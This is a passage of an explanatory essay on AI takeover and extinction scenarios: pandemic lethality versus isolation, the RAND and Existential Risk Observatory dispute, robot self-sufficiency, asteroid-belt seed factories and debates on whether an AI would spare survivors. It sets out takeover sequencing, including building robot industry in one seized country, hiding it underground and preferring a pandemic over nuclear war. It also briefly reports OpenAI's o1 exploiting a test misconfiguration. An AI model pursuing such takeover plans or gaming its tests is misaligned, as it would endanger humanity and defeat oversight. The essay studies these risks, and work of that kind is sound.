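| 99.99% | 820,000 | 9 million | 83 million |
| 100% | None | 8.2 million | 82 million |

If a disease kills 90% of the people it infects, isolation hardly changes the number of survivors, because most of them caught the disease and recovered. At 99.99% lethality, the number of survivors depends mainly on whether the disease reaches the last isolated communities, and making it deadlier would add almost no deaths. Survivors who recovered and survivors who were never infected are equal in number when the share of people the disease misses is about the same as the share of infected people who live.

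Whether the survivors can rebuild could depend greatly on who they are, as well as how many. If the disease reaches everybody and one person in ten thousand recovers, a city of a million people has a hundred left, most of them strangers to one another. If it instead never reaches 8.2 million people, those survivors are more likely to live in whole communities, with their families and tools.

Extinction would require both groups to shrink almost to nothing. If a population below 5,000 counts as extinct, no more than about one person in 1.6 million could survive by either route. Vermeer's team thought someone could probably make a disease close to 100% lethal and spread it rapidly around the world. They saw isolation as the main obstacle, because people would inevitably cut themselves off from one another during a pandemic that could end the species. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would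 then have to find the isolated communities and attack them in some other way.

Humans can control part of this obstacle. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, and the table gives one reason to agree with him. Earlier warning gives more people time to isolate, and at 99.99% lethality, raising the share of people the disease misses from 0.1% to 1% saves about 74 million lives.

The equation does not show how likely any of these values is, and it leaves out deaths from hunger, cold and lack of medicine once society stops working. A community that escapes the disease in the first month might also still catch it in the tenth. As The Sociable reports, the RAND team thought that an attacker might combine several methods, which would lower the lethality that a disease needed. They also warned that a surviving population could still die out later, because it would be much more vulnerable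 to the next natural disaster.

### What if the AI had as long as it liked?

The scenarios so far assume a single campaign, after which the survivors are through the worst. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's future, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND was wrong to assume this, because those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country.

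The Observatory says an AI might not need to kill a larger share of people than that to take control, and could make resistance even less likely by manipulating what people believe. It could also hire people to do whatever it could not do itself. Once in control, it could cause human extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and over any length of time. One commenter defending the article adds that the AI would have billions of years to do it.

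If this is right, isolation only gives people more time. A community that can hide from a pandemic may not be able to hide for five hundred years from an AI that controls the rest of the planet. The Observatory also complains that RAND considered only three methods, when nobody has shown that an advanced AI, which would be much cleverer than Vermeer's team, would confine itself to those.

Readers raised two objections in the article's comments. One reader wanted a concrete example of how an AI would wipe people out, a fair request that people who worry about AI often struggle to meet. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". But the Observatory's argument depends less on a clever new weapon than the objection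 suggests. Genocides have shown that a government can kill large numbers of the people it controls with quite simple means.

A commenter also pointed out that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping people out. This supports RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons but doesn't answer the wider point, because an AI that controlled everything would not need to rely on those weapons.

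RAND and the Observatory also agree more than the tone of the article suggests. Vermeer writes that killing everyone would take follow-up actions after society had begun to collapse, which is why his list of requirements includes an AI that can carry on without people. The Observatory's AI meets this requirement if it has machines to maintain it, or keeps enough people working for it until it has them. Both therefore agree that an AI would need to have extinction as a goal and survive long enough to cause it. The Observatory thinks an AI that had taken over could easily survive that long.

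Even with plenty of time, an AI might not kill all the survivors. Suppose that 8.2 million people were left after a pandemic, and that an AI killed 1% of them every year. If births only just made up for deaths from other causes, the population would take about 740 years to fall below 5,000. But populations can grow, and the world's grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s. At that rate, the number of survivors would rise despite the killing. An AI would have to make a determined effort to wipe them out, and whether it would do so depends on its goals.

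The Rotterdam example also counts against the survivor scenario. If an AI could take over the world by killing one person in 8,000, it would have much less reason to kill billions first. The likelier result would be a takeover in which, at least at first, most people live and nobody has any say. A mass killing makes more sense for an AI that cannot get people to submit, or cannot wait until they do. The Dutch got their country back after five years, but only because armies from outside defeated Germany, and a worldwide takeover would leave no outside armies.

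RAND's conclusion about today's nuclear arsenals still holds, because the Observatory gives no reason to think the weapons could reach everyone. The conclusion that a disease would have difficulty reaching isolated communities also holds, as long as it describes the outbreak and not the centuries afterwards. Vermeer's summary that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone is more doubtful. It may be true of an AI that has to kill everyone before its power fails or people manage to fight back, but it does not follow for an AI that has already won and can maintain itself.

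### What today's systems can do

RAND's findings are from May 2025. Those that depend on what AI can do and what people allow it to control will go out of date first, because both can change within months, while the number of warheads and where people live change slowly.

According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND concluded that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if governments built AI into their decisions about nuclear weapons or if an AI gained access without permission. The Existential Risk Observatory finds the same report more worrying, saying that RAND considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons and treated two as serious risks, though the researchers did not expect extinction. These readings are compatible if the danger lies mostly in the future, but a summary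 can easily omit "at present." The distinction between nuclear war and extinction matters for the survivor scenario, which requires a war that some people survive.

RAND's researchers still expected people to oversee and carry out an attack using disease. An AI acting for itself would need either human helpers or generally capable robots. The Observatory replies that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire or persuade people in the meantime. RAND's researchers also thought that if enough people died today, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. A present-day AI could perhaps contribute to an enormous number of deaths, but it would probably not keep running for long afterwards.

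Some evidence suggests that people are already trying to use AI for dangerous biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. In one case, someone wanted help with a research proposal that could have contributed to better vaccines or made a pathogen more dangerous. Blocked requests don't show whether the people asking could have succeeded with the answers, and a company can only count the attempts it notices.

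In the Los Angeles Times article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and thinks AI companies like them because they help with recruitment. He may be right about recruitment, but a company's motive for repeating a warning doesn't affect how many people a famine would kill. Many of the researchers in the article are more worried about people or governments using AI against their enemies than about an AI that decides to attack on its own. Their point is more useful, because if people used an AI to start a nuclear war or a pandemic, billions could die and many could survive without an AI takeover. The survivors would live alongside whoever had given the orders and an AI that might have no plans of its own.

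## Could an AI live without people and move to the asteroid belt?

An AI that killed most people today would soon run out of electricity. Its chips need power stations, which need fuel and repairs, and broken chips need replacements from some of the most complicated factories in the world. People still do much of this work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She gave this figure in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, and he agreed. Nobody has counted how many people are involved, and Cotra would like someone to do it.

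A 99% death toll would leave 80 million people, but survivors who farmed or fished in remote places could not run the AI's power grids, mines and chip factories. The AI would have to choose its survivors carefully, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, or learn to do without people.

In a post from January 2026, Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them. An AI could attack before it reached this point if it kept the human workers it still needed. If it needed only a thousand, it could bribe, deceive or force them to stay. Cotra wants to track how many people AI depends on as the number falls, because a takeover that needs a thousand helpers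 is much easier than one that needs a million.

### Robots first, then the attack

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, works out what this dependence means for the order of events. Many stories about AI killing everyone rely on nanotechnology, usually microscopic machines that copy themselves. An AI could build these machines secretly within weeks, use them to strike everybody at the same moment, and then run on them without people or a power grid. But many readers doubt that such machines or superintelligence are possible, so Turchin looks for a scenario that needs neither.

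In his version, an AI first gains control of one country and rules it through human puppets. There it builds robots that build more robots, until it has an economy that works without people. It attacks the rest of the world only after that, so it never depends on anybody it is about to kill. An AI that was content to rule people could force them to work for it instead of building robots, but their labor would not help it in the asteroid belt.

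The AI is most vulnerable during construction, because other countries could bomb the factories if they noticed them before the robots were ready. Turchin suggests that the AI would build underground, but he also thinks its industry must grow to about the size of the world economy, which seems hard to hide. He names chip factories as the main difficulty and suggests that construction might take around a year in total. He gives no calculation, and people now take several years to build a single advanced chip factory.

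The order also affects which weapon makes sense. A large nuclear war would wreck the power grids and factories that the AI had just automated, and smoke in the stratosphere could dim its solar panels for years. A pandemic would leave the machines intact. An AI with most of its industry on Earth therefore has a reason to avoid nuclear war, unless it has already moved enough of that industry off Earth.

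### How close are the robots?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra mostly blames their software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a large part of the problem. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and a cut finger heals, whereas a robot with a worn-out elbow motor goes back to the factory. He has also seen promising robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he reported on delivery robots that drove on the pavements of a university campus and looked ready to appear everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since, but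 the robots are still not everywhere.

If companies made 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made a million within seven years, ten million within ten and a hundred million within fourteen. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee talks about a hundred million or a billion. That difference adds about a decade, much less than the gap between their forecasts. The bigger disagreement is about when the doubling can start, because the robots must first be good enough and last long enough to be worth making.

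They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on these tasks because it is profitable, and that sufficiently capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. AIs would then have most of the knowledge before any attack, but if she is wrong, an AI could kill the only people who knew how to make its replacement parts.

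Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest, since that will often cost less than a humanoid robot. An AI's supply chain could then look almost independent and still need somebody at a mine in Chile. But this argument is about cost, and an AI that already ran a country, as in Turchin's scenario, could build expensive robots at a loss. The number of robots in ordinary factories may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly it could do without people.

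### How rich is the belt?

The asteroid belt has far less material to mine than the Earth or even the Moon. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (2026) gives the belt's total mass as about 2.39 × 10²¹ kg, give or take 20%. The Earth is about 2,500 times heavier, and the Moon is about 30 times heavier. Spread over the Earth's surface, the whole belt would make a layer of rock less than two kilometres thick.

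Astronomers work out the belt's mass from how its gravity disturbs the planets' movements. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (2018) adds the masses of 301 large asteroids to an estimate for the smaller bodies and dust, which it puts at only about 4.5% of the total. The dwarf planet Ceres alone has 39% of the mass. An industry that used up the belt would spend most of its time taking apart a few large bodies.

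The belt is still vast compared with any existing industry. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) put the world's annual industrial output at roughly four billion tonnes. At that rate the belt would last about 600 million years.

The asteroid belt's main advantage is weak gravity. A rocket needs to reach 11.2 km/s to escape from the Earth but only about 0.5 km/s from Ceres. Since the energy grows with the square of the speed, lifting a kilogram off Ceres takes nearly 500 times less energy. The material is also easier to reach. Most of the Earth's iron is in its core, thousands of kilometres down, while collisions have broken some asteroids open and exposed their insides. And there is no rain, mud or rust to damage the machines.

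Sunlight is much weaker in the asteroid belt. Its intensity falls with the square of the distance from the Sun, so at 2.7 times the Earth's distance a square metre receives 1,361 ÷ 2.7² ≈ 187 watts, compared with 1,361 watts in space near the Earth. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, points out that a solar panel in Earth orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. A panel in the asteroid belt would lose nearly all of that advantage and receive about as much energy as the one on the ground.

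Other destinations look better in some ways.

| Destination | Mass | Sunlight per square metre | Escape speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 1,361 watts, with two-week nights | 2.4 km/s |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | About 9,100 watts | 4.3 km/s |
| Eros, a large near-Earth asteroid | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ kg | About 640 watts | 0.01 km/s |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | About 187 watts | 0.5 km/s from Ceres |

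Mercury has far more material than the belt and nearly fifty times the sunlight, so an AI that wanted as much energy as possible might prefer it. However, it is hot, and spacecraft need a lot of fuel to slow down enough to stop there. The Moon is only three days from Earth, and its polar ice contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, which industry needs and most lunar rock lacks. Near-Earth asteroids have very weak gravity and get fairly strong sunlight, but they contain little material in total. It would therefore make more sense for an AI to start somewhere closer and expand to the belt after using that up.

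### Growth from a seed factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group worked out how a factory on the Moon might build copies of itself. In the design that Freitas and Gilbreath published, a 100-tonne "seed" lands on the surface and unpacks over a year. Paving robots lay down a platform, other machines put up a solar canopy, and the factory then digs up lunar soil. It uses 1.7 megawatts of power and makes 100 tonnes of products a year, enough for a complete copy.

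Large projects go much faster when machines can copy themselves. The book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts a calculation for making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of equipment. A factory that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years.

The growth is easy to calculate if every copy works as well as the original:

number of doublings = log₂(final mass ÷ seed mass)

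A factory that starts at 10⁵ kg, the mass of NASA's seed, would have to double about 43 times (log₂(10¹³) ≈ 43) to reach 10¹⁸ kg, which is still only about 0.04% of the belt's mass. Starting with a seed ten times as heavy would reduce this by just over three doublings, so the time depends much more on how fast the factory copies itself than on how much equipment the AI sends.

| Time per doubling | Output matches world industry of 1980 | Mass reaches 10¹⁸ kg |
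|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 year | 25 years | 43 years |
| 2 years | 53 years | 86 years |
| 10 years | 286 years | 432 years |

NASA's group counted two calendar years for every working year, which fits the Moon's two-week nights, so even their design belongs in the third row. They also considered a faster version in which all the machines work together on the next copy instead of each building its own. The factory would then grow by a factor of about 2.7 per working year and reach 10¹⁸ kg in around 30 working years.

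Doubling every month would take a lot of power. If the factory needed as much energy per kilogram as NASA's design, copying itself twelve times as fast would take about 20 megawatts. In the belt, supplying that would take about 360,000 square metres of 30% efficient solar panels. For the whole factory to weigh 100 tonnes, the panels could weigh no more than about 275 grams per square metre, and that leaves nothing for the furnaces, robots and computers. Even one doubling a year would need about 30,000 square metres of panels. Lightweight mirrors, nuclear reactors or much more efficient processes could help, but an AI would have to invent or build them. Monthly doubling may be possible for a superintelligence, but it isn't a safe assumption.

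Growth would also depend on manufacturing speed. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) estimated that with the commercial 3D printers of their time, which made 0.10 to 0.15 kg of parts an hour, each generation of lunar machines might need up to ten years to build the next. They thought casting parts in moulds could cut this to months. Growth would also slow when a factory had used up its asteroid and needed to send machines to another one.

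### The parts nobody has learned to make in space

All these figures assume that the factory can make every part of itself, a property engineers call *closure*. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for a machine to build a copy of itself, but he took the parts as given. A real factory has to make its own ball bearings, then the machines that make ball bearings, then the parts of those machines. This list of things to make eventually ends if each item adds fewer than one new item on average, but grows forever if each adds more than one.

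Studies that Freitas and Gilbreath cite found that space factories making particular products could supply 90% to 96% of their own needs. People sometimes call the rest, which includes microelectronics and precision instruments, "vitamin parts" because a factory needs only small amounts of them but cannot run without them. Freitas and Gilbreath also wrote that nobody knew how small a fully self-sufficient machine economy could be.

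Later designs have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that makes simple machines from local material but gets most of its complicated machinery from Earth. If the factory were in the belt, astronauts would run it. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a probe that builds thousands of robots from an asteroid, but it too brings a package of materials. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats almost complete closure as the most critical issue for the idea.

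Importing even 4% of 10¹⁸ kg would mean shipping 40 trillion tonnes, or 10,000 times the world's entire industrial output in 1980. An AI could carry enough chips for the first few doublings, but would then need to make its own. If it had just killed the people who run Earth's chip factories, it would have to be able to make chips without them, on Earth or in the asteroid belt.

Metzger and colleagues, several of whom worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, suggested that a lunar industry could become self-sufficient in stages. Modern machines from Earth would first build cruder ones out of poor alloys, roughly at the level of eighteenth-century technology. Each generation would then improve on the last and need fewer imported electronic parts, until the fifth could make its own computer chips and the sixth could make everything. In their model, this takes about 20 years and between 12 and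 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth.

They did not include the cost of developing the technology, and they called their own assessment "very rough". Much of their optimism depended on robots becoming clever enough to build chip-making machines as easily as people do. A superintelligence would be clever enough by definition, so that assumption is safer in the survivor scenario than in their plan for NASA. But making chips also requires pure materials, dust-free rooms and extremely precise tools, and no one has yet made a working computer chip from lunar soil or asteroid rock.

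Heat is a more ordinary difficulty. On Earth, air and water carry heat away from machines, but in a vacuum they can only radiate it. The power that a surface radiates is

P = A × σ × T⁴

where A is its area, T its temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Because of the fourth power, a furnace wall at 1,400 K sheds about 200 times as much heat per square metre as a chip's radiator at 370 K. Smelting metal in space is therefore easier to cool than thinking about it. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that a megawatt of computing near the Earth would need about 2,500 square metres of radiators and 5,640 square metres of solar panels. In the belt, the same computers would need about seven times the panel area, roughly six football pitches.

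### What do orbital data centres show about cost?

Companies have begun trying to put AI computers in space for commercial reasons. On 25 November 2026, American regulators allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites carrying them, as Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026) reported. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that SpaceX must launch 100,000 of them by November 2035 and finish by November 2040. Google launched an experimental satellite for its own project in October 2026. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists further applications from Blue Origin for 51,600 satellites and from the startup Starcloud for up to 88,000. The companies hope to build these networks, but none exists yet.

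Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google argue that falling launch prices could make such projects reasonable. SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. They estimate that if this trend continued, the price could reach $200 per kilogram by about 2035, though this would take around 180 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. At that price, launching a kilowatt of solar power would cost about $810 per year of use if the satellites resembled SpaceX's present ones. American data centres now pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity.

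van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, likewise finds that launching a gigawatt of computing might cost only $2 billion, compared with $35 billion to $60 billion to build a data centre of that size on Earth. But he takes the weight of the satellites from Elon Musk, who expects ten kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gets 34 to 59. With his figures, the launch would cost about $7 billion to $12 billion at the same price per kilogram. To compete with data centres on Earth, Turyshev calculates, a company could spend no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching a satellite together. The public launch price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket alone is between 3.4 and 13.5 times that. *Space AI Infrastructure*, another 2026 study, also considers an immediate jump to full data centres in orbit impractical (*Space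 AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes starting with small AI systems on individual satellites).

This work makes it more plausible that AI could run in space, but the satellites are made in factories on Earth. According to van Berkel, they last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere. The companies plan to replace them rather than repair them. An AI that moved into orbit and then killed the people who build and launch satellites would have about five years of computing left. Robots on the ground could launch replacements, but an AI with those robots would already have much of the self-sufficient industry it needed.

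The costs also apply mainly to the seed. If an AI ships 100 tonnes to an asteroid and the machines there make the rest, it hardly matters whether the rocket costs $200 or $2,000 per kilogram. At the higher price, lifting 100 tonnes into Earth orbit would cost $200 million, a small fraction of the cost of one large data centre. Getting from there to the belt would cost more, but money is unlikely to stop an AI that has taken over the world, although the missing parts might.

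Yamakawa (2024) studied which technologies an AI would need to sustain itself, and raised the possibility that operating in space could help it acquire them sooner. This idea came from an analysis by Google's language model Gemini, so it is a hypothesis to investigate and only weak evidence that space would help.

### One AI, two places

The route to Ceres that uses the least energy is half of an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and Ceres's orbit at the other, and it takes about 1.3 years. Earth and Ceres line up for this route about once every fifteen months. If a seed factory broke on arrival, a spare part from Earth could easily take two years or more, so the AI would need to send plenty of spares with the factory, or machines that could make them.

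Metzger and colleagues planned a fleet of six spacecraft to carry the industry from the Moon to the belt. The fleet would deliver 72 tonnes of equipment and burn about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, or nearly 20 tonnes for every tonne delivered. They thought the lunar factories would have made more than enough propellant by then.

A signal from Earth would take roughly 15 to 31 minutes to reach machines in the asteroid belt, depending on orbital positions, and a reply would take as long again. An operator on Earth can guide a robot's hands on the Moon, where the round trip takes about 2.5 seconds, but a robot that dropped a bolt in the belt would have to wait at least half an hour for advice. The AI would therefore need to send a copy of itself, or some other system that could make decisions alone.

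An AI also could not think as a single system across Earth and the asteroid belt. Training a large AI model requires chips to constantly exchange huge amounts of data. In Google's design, the satellites fly only 100 to 200 metres from their neighbours so that their laser links can carry enough data, and van Berkel still doubts that training the largest models in orbit could compete with training them on Earth. An AI in the belt and an AI on Earth could send each other plans and discoveries, but they would have to learn separately.

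Sending a copy of itself to run industry in the asteroid belt would be risky for the AI. The copy would start with the same aims but might not keep them after years of learning from different experiences. It would also control an industry that was growing much faster than anyone on Earth could inspect it. A cautious AI might therefore keep its distant factories simple, or wait to send them until it knew how to make successors that shared its aims. An AI that did neither could find itself with a rival in the belt. It would then have a reason to defend the Earth as a base, which would put the survivors in the middle of any conflict.

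### Why leave what is already here?

A simpler objection to the move is that Earth's resources are closer. People know that asteroids contain an enormous amount of metal, but they still dig mines in Australia because it is nearer. Better spaceflight would make asteroids more attractive to an AI than they are to people, but the same skills would also make mining, drilling and building on Earth easier. Earth also already has roads, ports, power stations and chip factories that the AI could use, while in the belt it would have to build its infrastructure from rock.

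An AI can build both on Earth and in the asteroid belt, and sending 100 tonnes of equipment to the belt would hardly slow down its mines on Earth. The usual argument for leaving is that weather, corrosion and strong gravity make the Earth a poor place for machines. That is a good reason to build new factories elsewhere, especially if their products will stay in space.

The growth figures strengthen this objection. A factory in the belt that doubled every year would take about 25 years to match the world's industry in 1980. If it doubled every two years, it would take more than half a century. Until then, assuming most of the Earth's factories survived the attack, the AI's largest industrial base would be on Earth. The survivors would have to stay alive alongside it for those decades before the AI could do without the Earth.

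## Why would an AI leave anyone alive?

If an AI's largest factories stayed on Earth for decades, it would have plenty of time to look for any survivors. A million drones could search the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land if each covered a patch about 12 kilometres across, and the robot economy in *AI 2027* makes a million robots every month. Some people might hide in caves or at sea for a while, but farmers in the open would survive only if the AI let them.

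### What an indifferent AI would take

Nate Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* for people who think that a superintelligence with no interest in humans would ignore them. One objection he answers is that the AI would leave people alone and mine asteroids, because there is so much energy elsewhere.

Soares argues that an AI with other sources of energy would still collect plants, animals and people if it placed no value on them and got more energy out of them than it spent collecting them. He recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked this for years. The extra energy could let the AI's probes leave earlier and reach galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. The AI could also kill everyone by taking the Sun apart or surrounding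 it with collectors.

Soares adds a reason that has nothing to do with resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to watch for secret AI projects forever. This argument is more convincing for a world of eight billion people than for one of eighty million farmers and fishers, who would have no chip factories and would need decades, at the very least, to build any. The AI would get a lot of warning, though it would still have a reason to keep checking.

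Soares isn't reassured by the fact that people keep some animals they could kill. Cows are still around partly because nobody can yet turn the same material into something more useful. Horses became much rarer after cars were invented, and the remaining ones are kept because some people like them. He argues that an AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better worker or trading partner would do so unless it enjoyed having people around.

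Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, attacks a claim he hears from people who want AI development to go faster. They say that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone. It is true that the Earth catches very little of the Sun's light:

share = πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million km. If an AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output, it would have to give up that share of the energy to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily give.

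People might not be able to earn the sunlight they need by working for a superintelligence, even though economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs for buns saves the more productive country one hour of labour in 26, and the other country five hours in 50. The economists' result assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that people can produce more with the Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay.

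Yudkowsky also considers an AI that is content with a few gigawatts. He doubts that companies would settle for one, because if OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call that a failure and build another. Training AIs to solve hard problems also seems to make them persistent. When OpenAI tested its model o1 on breaking into a piece of software, the software failed to start. The model found a mistake in how the testers had set up their system and used it to start the software with a command to output the answer.

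Commercial pressure would disappear once an AI had killed the customers, so it can't explain why the AI would keep expanding. But an AI content with very little would have had no obvious reason to take over the world. Such an AI might also find that building a hard-working AI to serve it took the least effort.

### A price that both sides think is tiny

In the comments under Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses similarly small numbers to argue for the opposite conclusion. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. By Soares's figure, burning the entire biosphere would give the AI only about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on the biosphere in ten days.

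Sparing people would hinder the AI mostly by delaying its expansion. If it expanded as fast as possible, its industry would wreck the climate, which Christiano finds a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. Distant galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years, so the AI would lose only a minuscule share of them in that month.

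The disagreement is easier to see as a condition. An AI spares people if

w > c

where w is the share of its resources that it is willing to give up for them, and c is the share it would have to give up. Yudkowsky's essay is about an AI for which w is zero. Such an AI won't pay any price, so it makes no difference that c is only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Christiano mentions small numbers because they show how little the AI would have to care. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks people would willingly spend much more than that on things like preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

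They therefore agree that sparing people would take an AI few resources. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need only 800 gigawatts. That is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, although crops capture only a small fraction of the light that reaches them. An AI that wanted people to live could sustain them on one planet's sunlight, so the size of the solar system would hardly matter.

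Readers who commented on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* thought Arnault was a bad example. He has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who guessed that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader pointed out that people are asking the AI to let them keep something they already have, not to give them a present. These criticisms of the example are fair, but Arnault is a human living among other humans, and a superintelligence might have none of his reasons for giving. According to one comment, an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates and acknowledged that he gives money away, but for his own purposes and not to whoever asks, so even a generous person may give you nothing.

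Soares and Christiano were partly discussing different questions, as Soares's reply in *But why would the AI kill us?* shows. Soares meant to explain what happens if an AI is completely indifferent to people. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, and he doesn't rule out with high confidence that humanity would get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. Christiano wants to know how likely complete indifference is. He thinks the chance that a takeover kills billions is closer to 50% than to 99%.

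Christiano ranks indifference last among the most likely reasons for an AI to kill humanity. He is more worried about a war between AIs, in which even a few days' lead could decide the outcome and each side might seize whatever it can. A weak AI might also kill people because it has no other way to stop them from interfering. Or an AI might want something that conflicts with human life, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

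### Where slight concern might come from

Christiano's main evidence that an AI might care a little about humans is that humans care a little about weaker creatures. In a discussion under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argues that people care about what such creatures want, even when the creatures can do nothing for them. Many people who enjoy looking at cows, for example, would also like the cows to get what cows want. Humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has been able to study, so Christiano thinks it is odd to be confident that an AI would have millions of times less concern for others than humans do.

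One example is weak evidence, and it may not be a good one. A reader of the same discussion hates factory farming and would spend a large part of his money to end it. He wishes chickens well, but he wouldn't mind a future without them. An AI with the same attitude to humans would not torture them, but it might not bother to keep them alive.

An AI might also leave people alone without being fond of them. One commenter on Soares's earlier post suggests that an AI trained on human culture could learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. It would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those who already existed. This fits the survivor scenario better than affection does, since an affectionate AI would probably get involved in people's lives. But an AI that had killed most of humanity must have had little of this respect or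 been willing to override it.

Other powers could also give an AI a reason to spare people. Greenblatt suggests in his notes for Redwood Research that aliens the AI meets might compensate it for keeping humans alive. He also mentions acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate still do each other favours because each can predict how the other reasons. In Christiano's example, civilisations that survived their own AIs could run simulations of AIs that falsely believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat people kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people for the chance of a reward.

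Greenblatt guesses that 60% of the chance of an AI having slight concern for humans comes from trade and 40% from the AI's own values. Soares calls one theory of this kind "mumbojumbo". He accepts that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but it could do that without keeping anyone alive. In the survivor scenario, an AI that wanted to show a powerful stranger how well it treated weaker beings would have to explain what had happened to the other 99% of people. It might also find it easier to fake contented humans than to keep real ones, unless the strangers could check.

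### Why a little concern may not be enough

Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared slightly about people would usually spare them from its industrial expansion, but he gives three exceptions. The AI might be so impatient that it saw a month's delay as a large loss. Several AIs might be in a race in which none of them could risk slowing down. Or the AI might never get round to sparing people. People and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to whatever else they are doing, and an AI might be too, although he thinks a vast industrial project would make such priorities easier to fit in.

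He adds that an impatient AI is less likely to take over in the first place. If it cares mostly about the near future, much of what it wants may have lost its value by the time it finishes taking over, and it has more reason to accept a deal with humans.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the exception about cost with an AI that cares enough about you to pay $1 for your survival. If it is quickly taking the Earth apart, oxygen and food are no longer freely available, and keeping you alive takes an artificial habitat. That costs more than $1, so the AI doesn't provide it.

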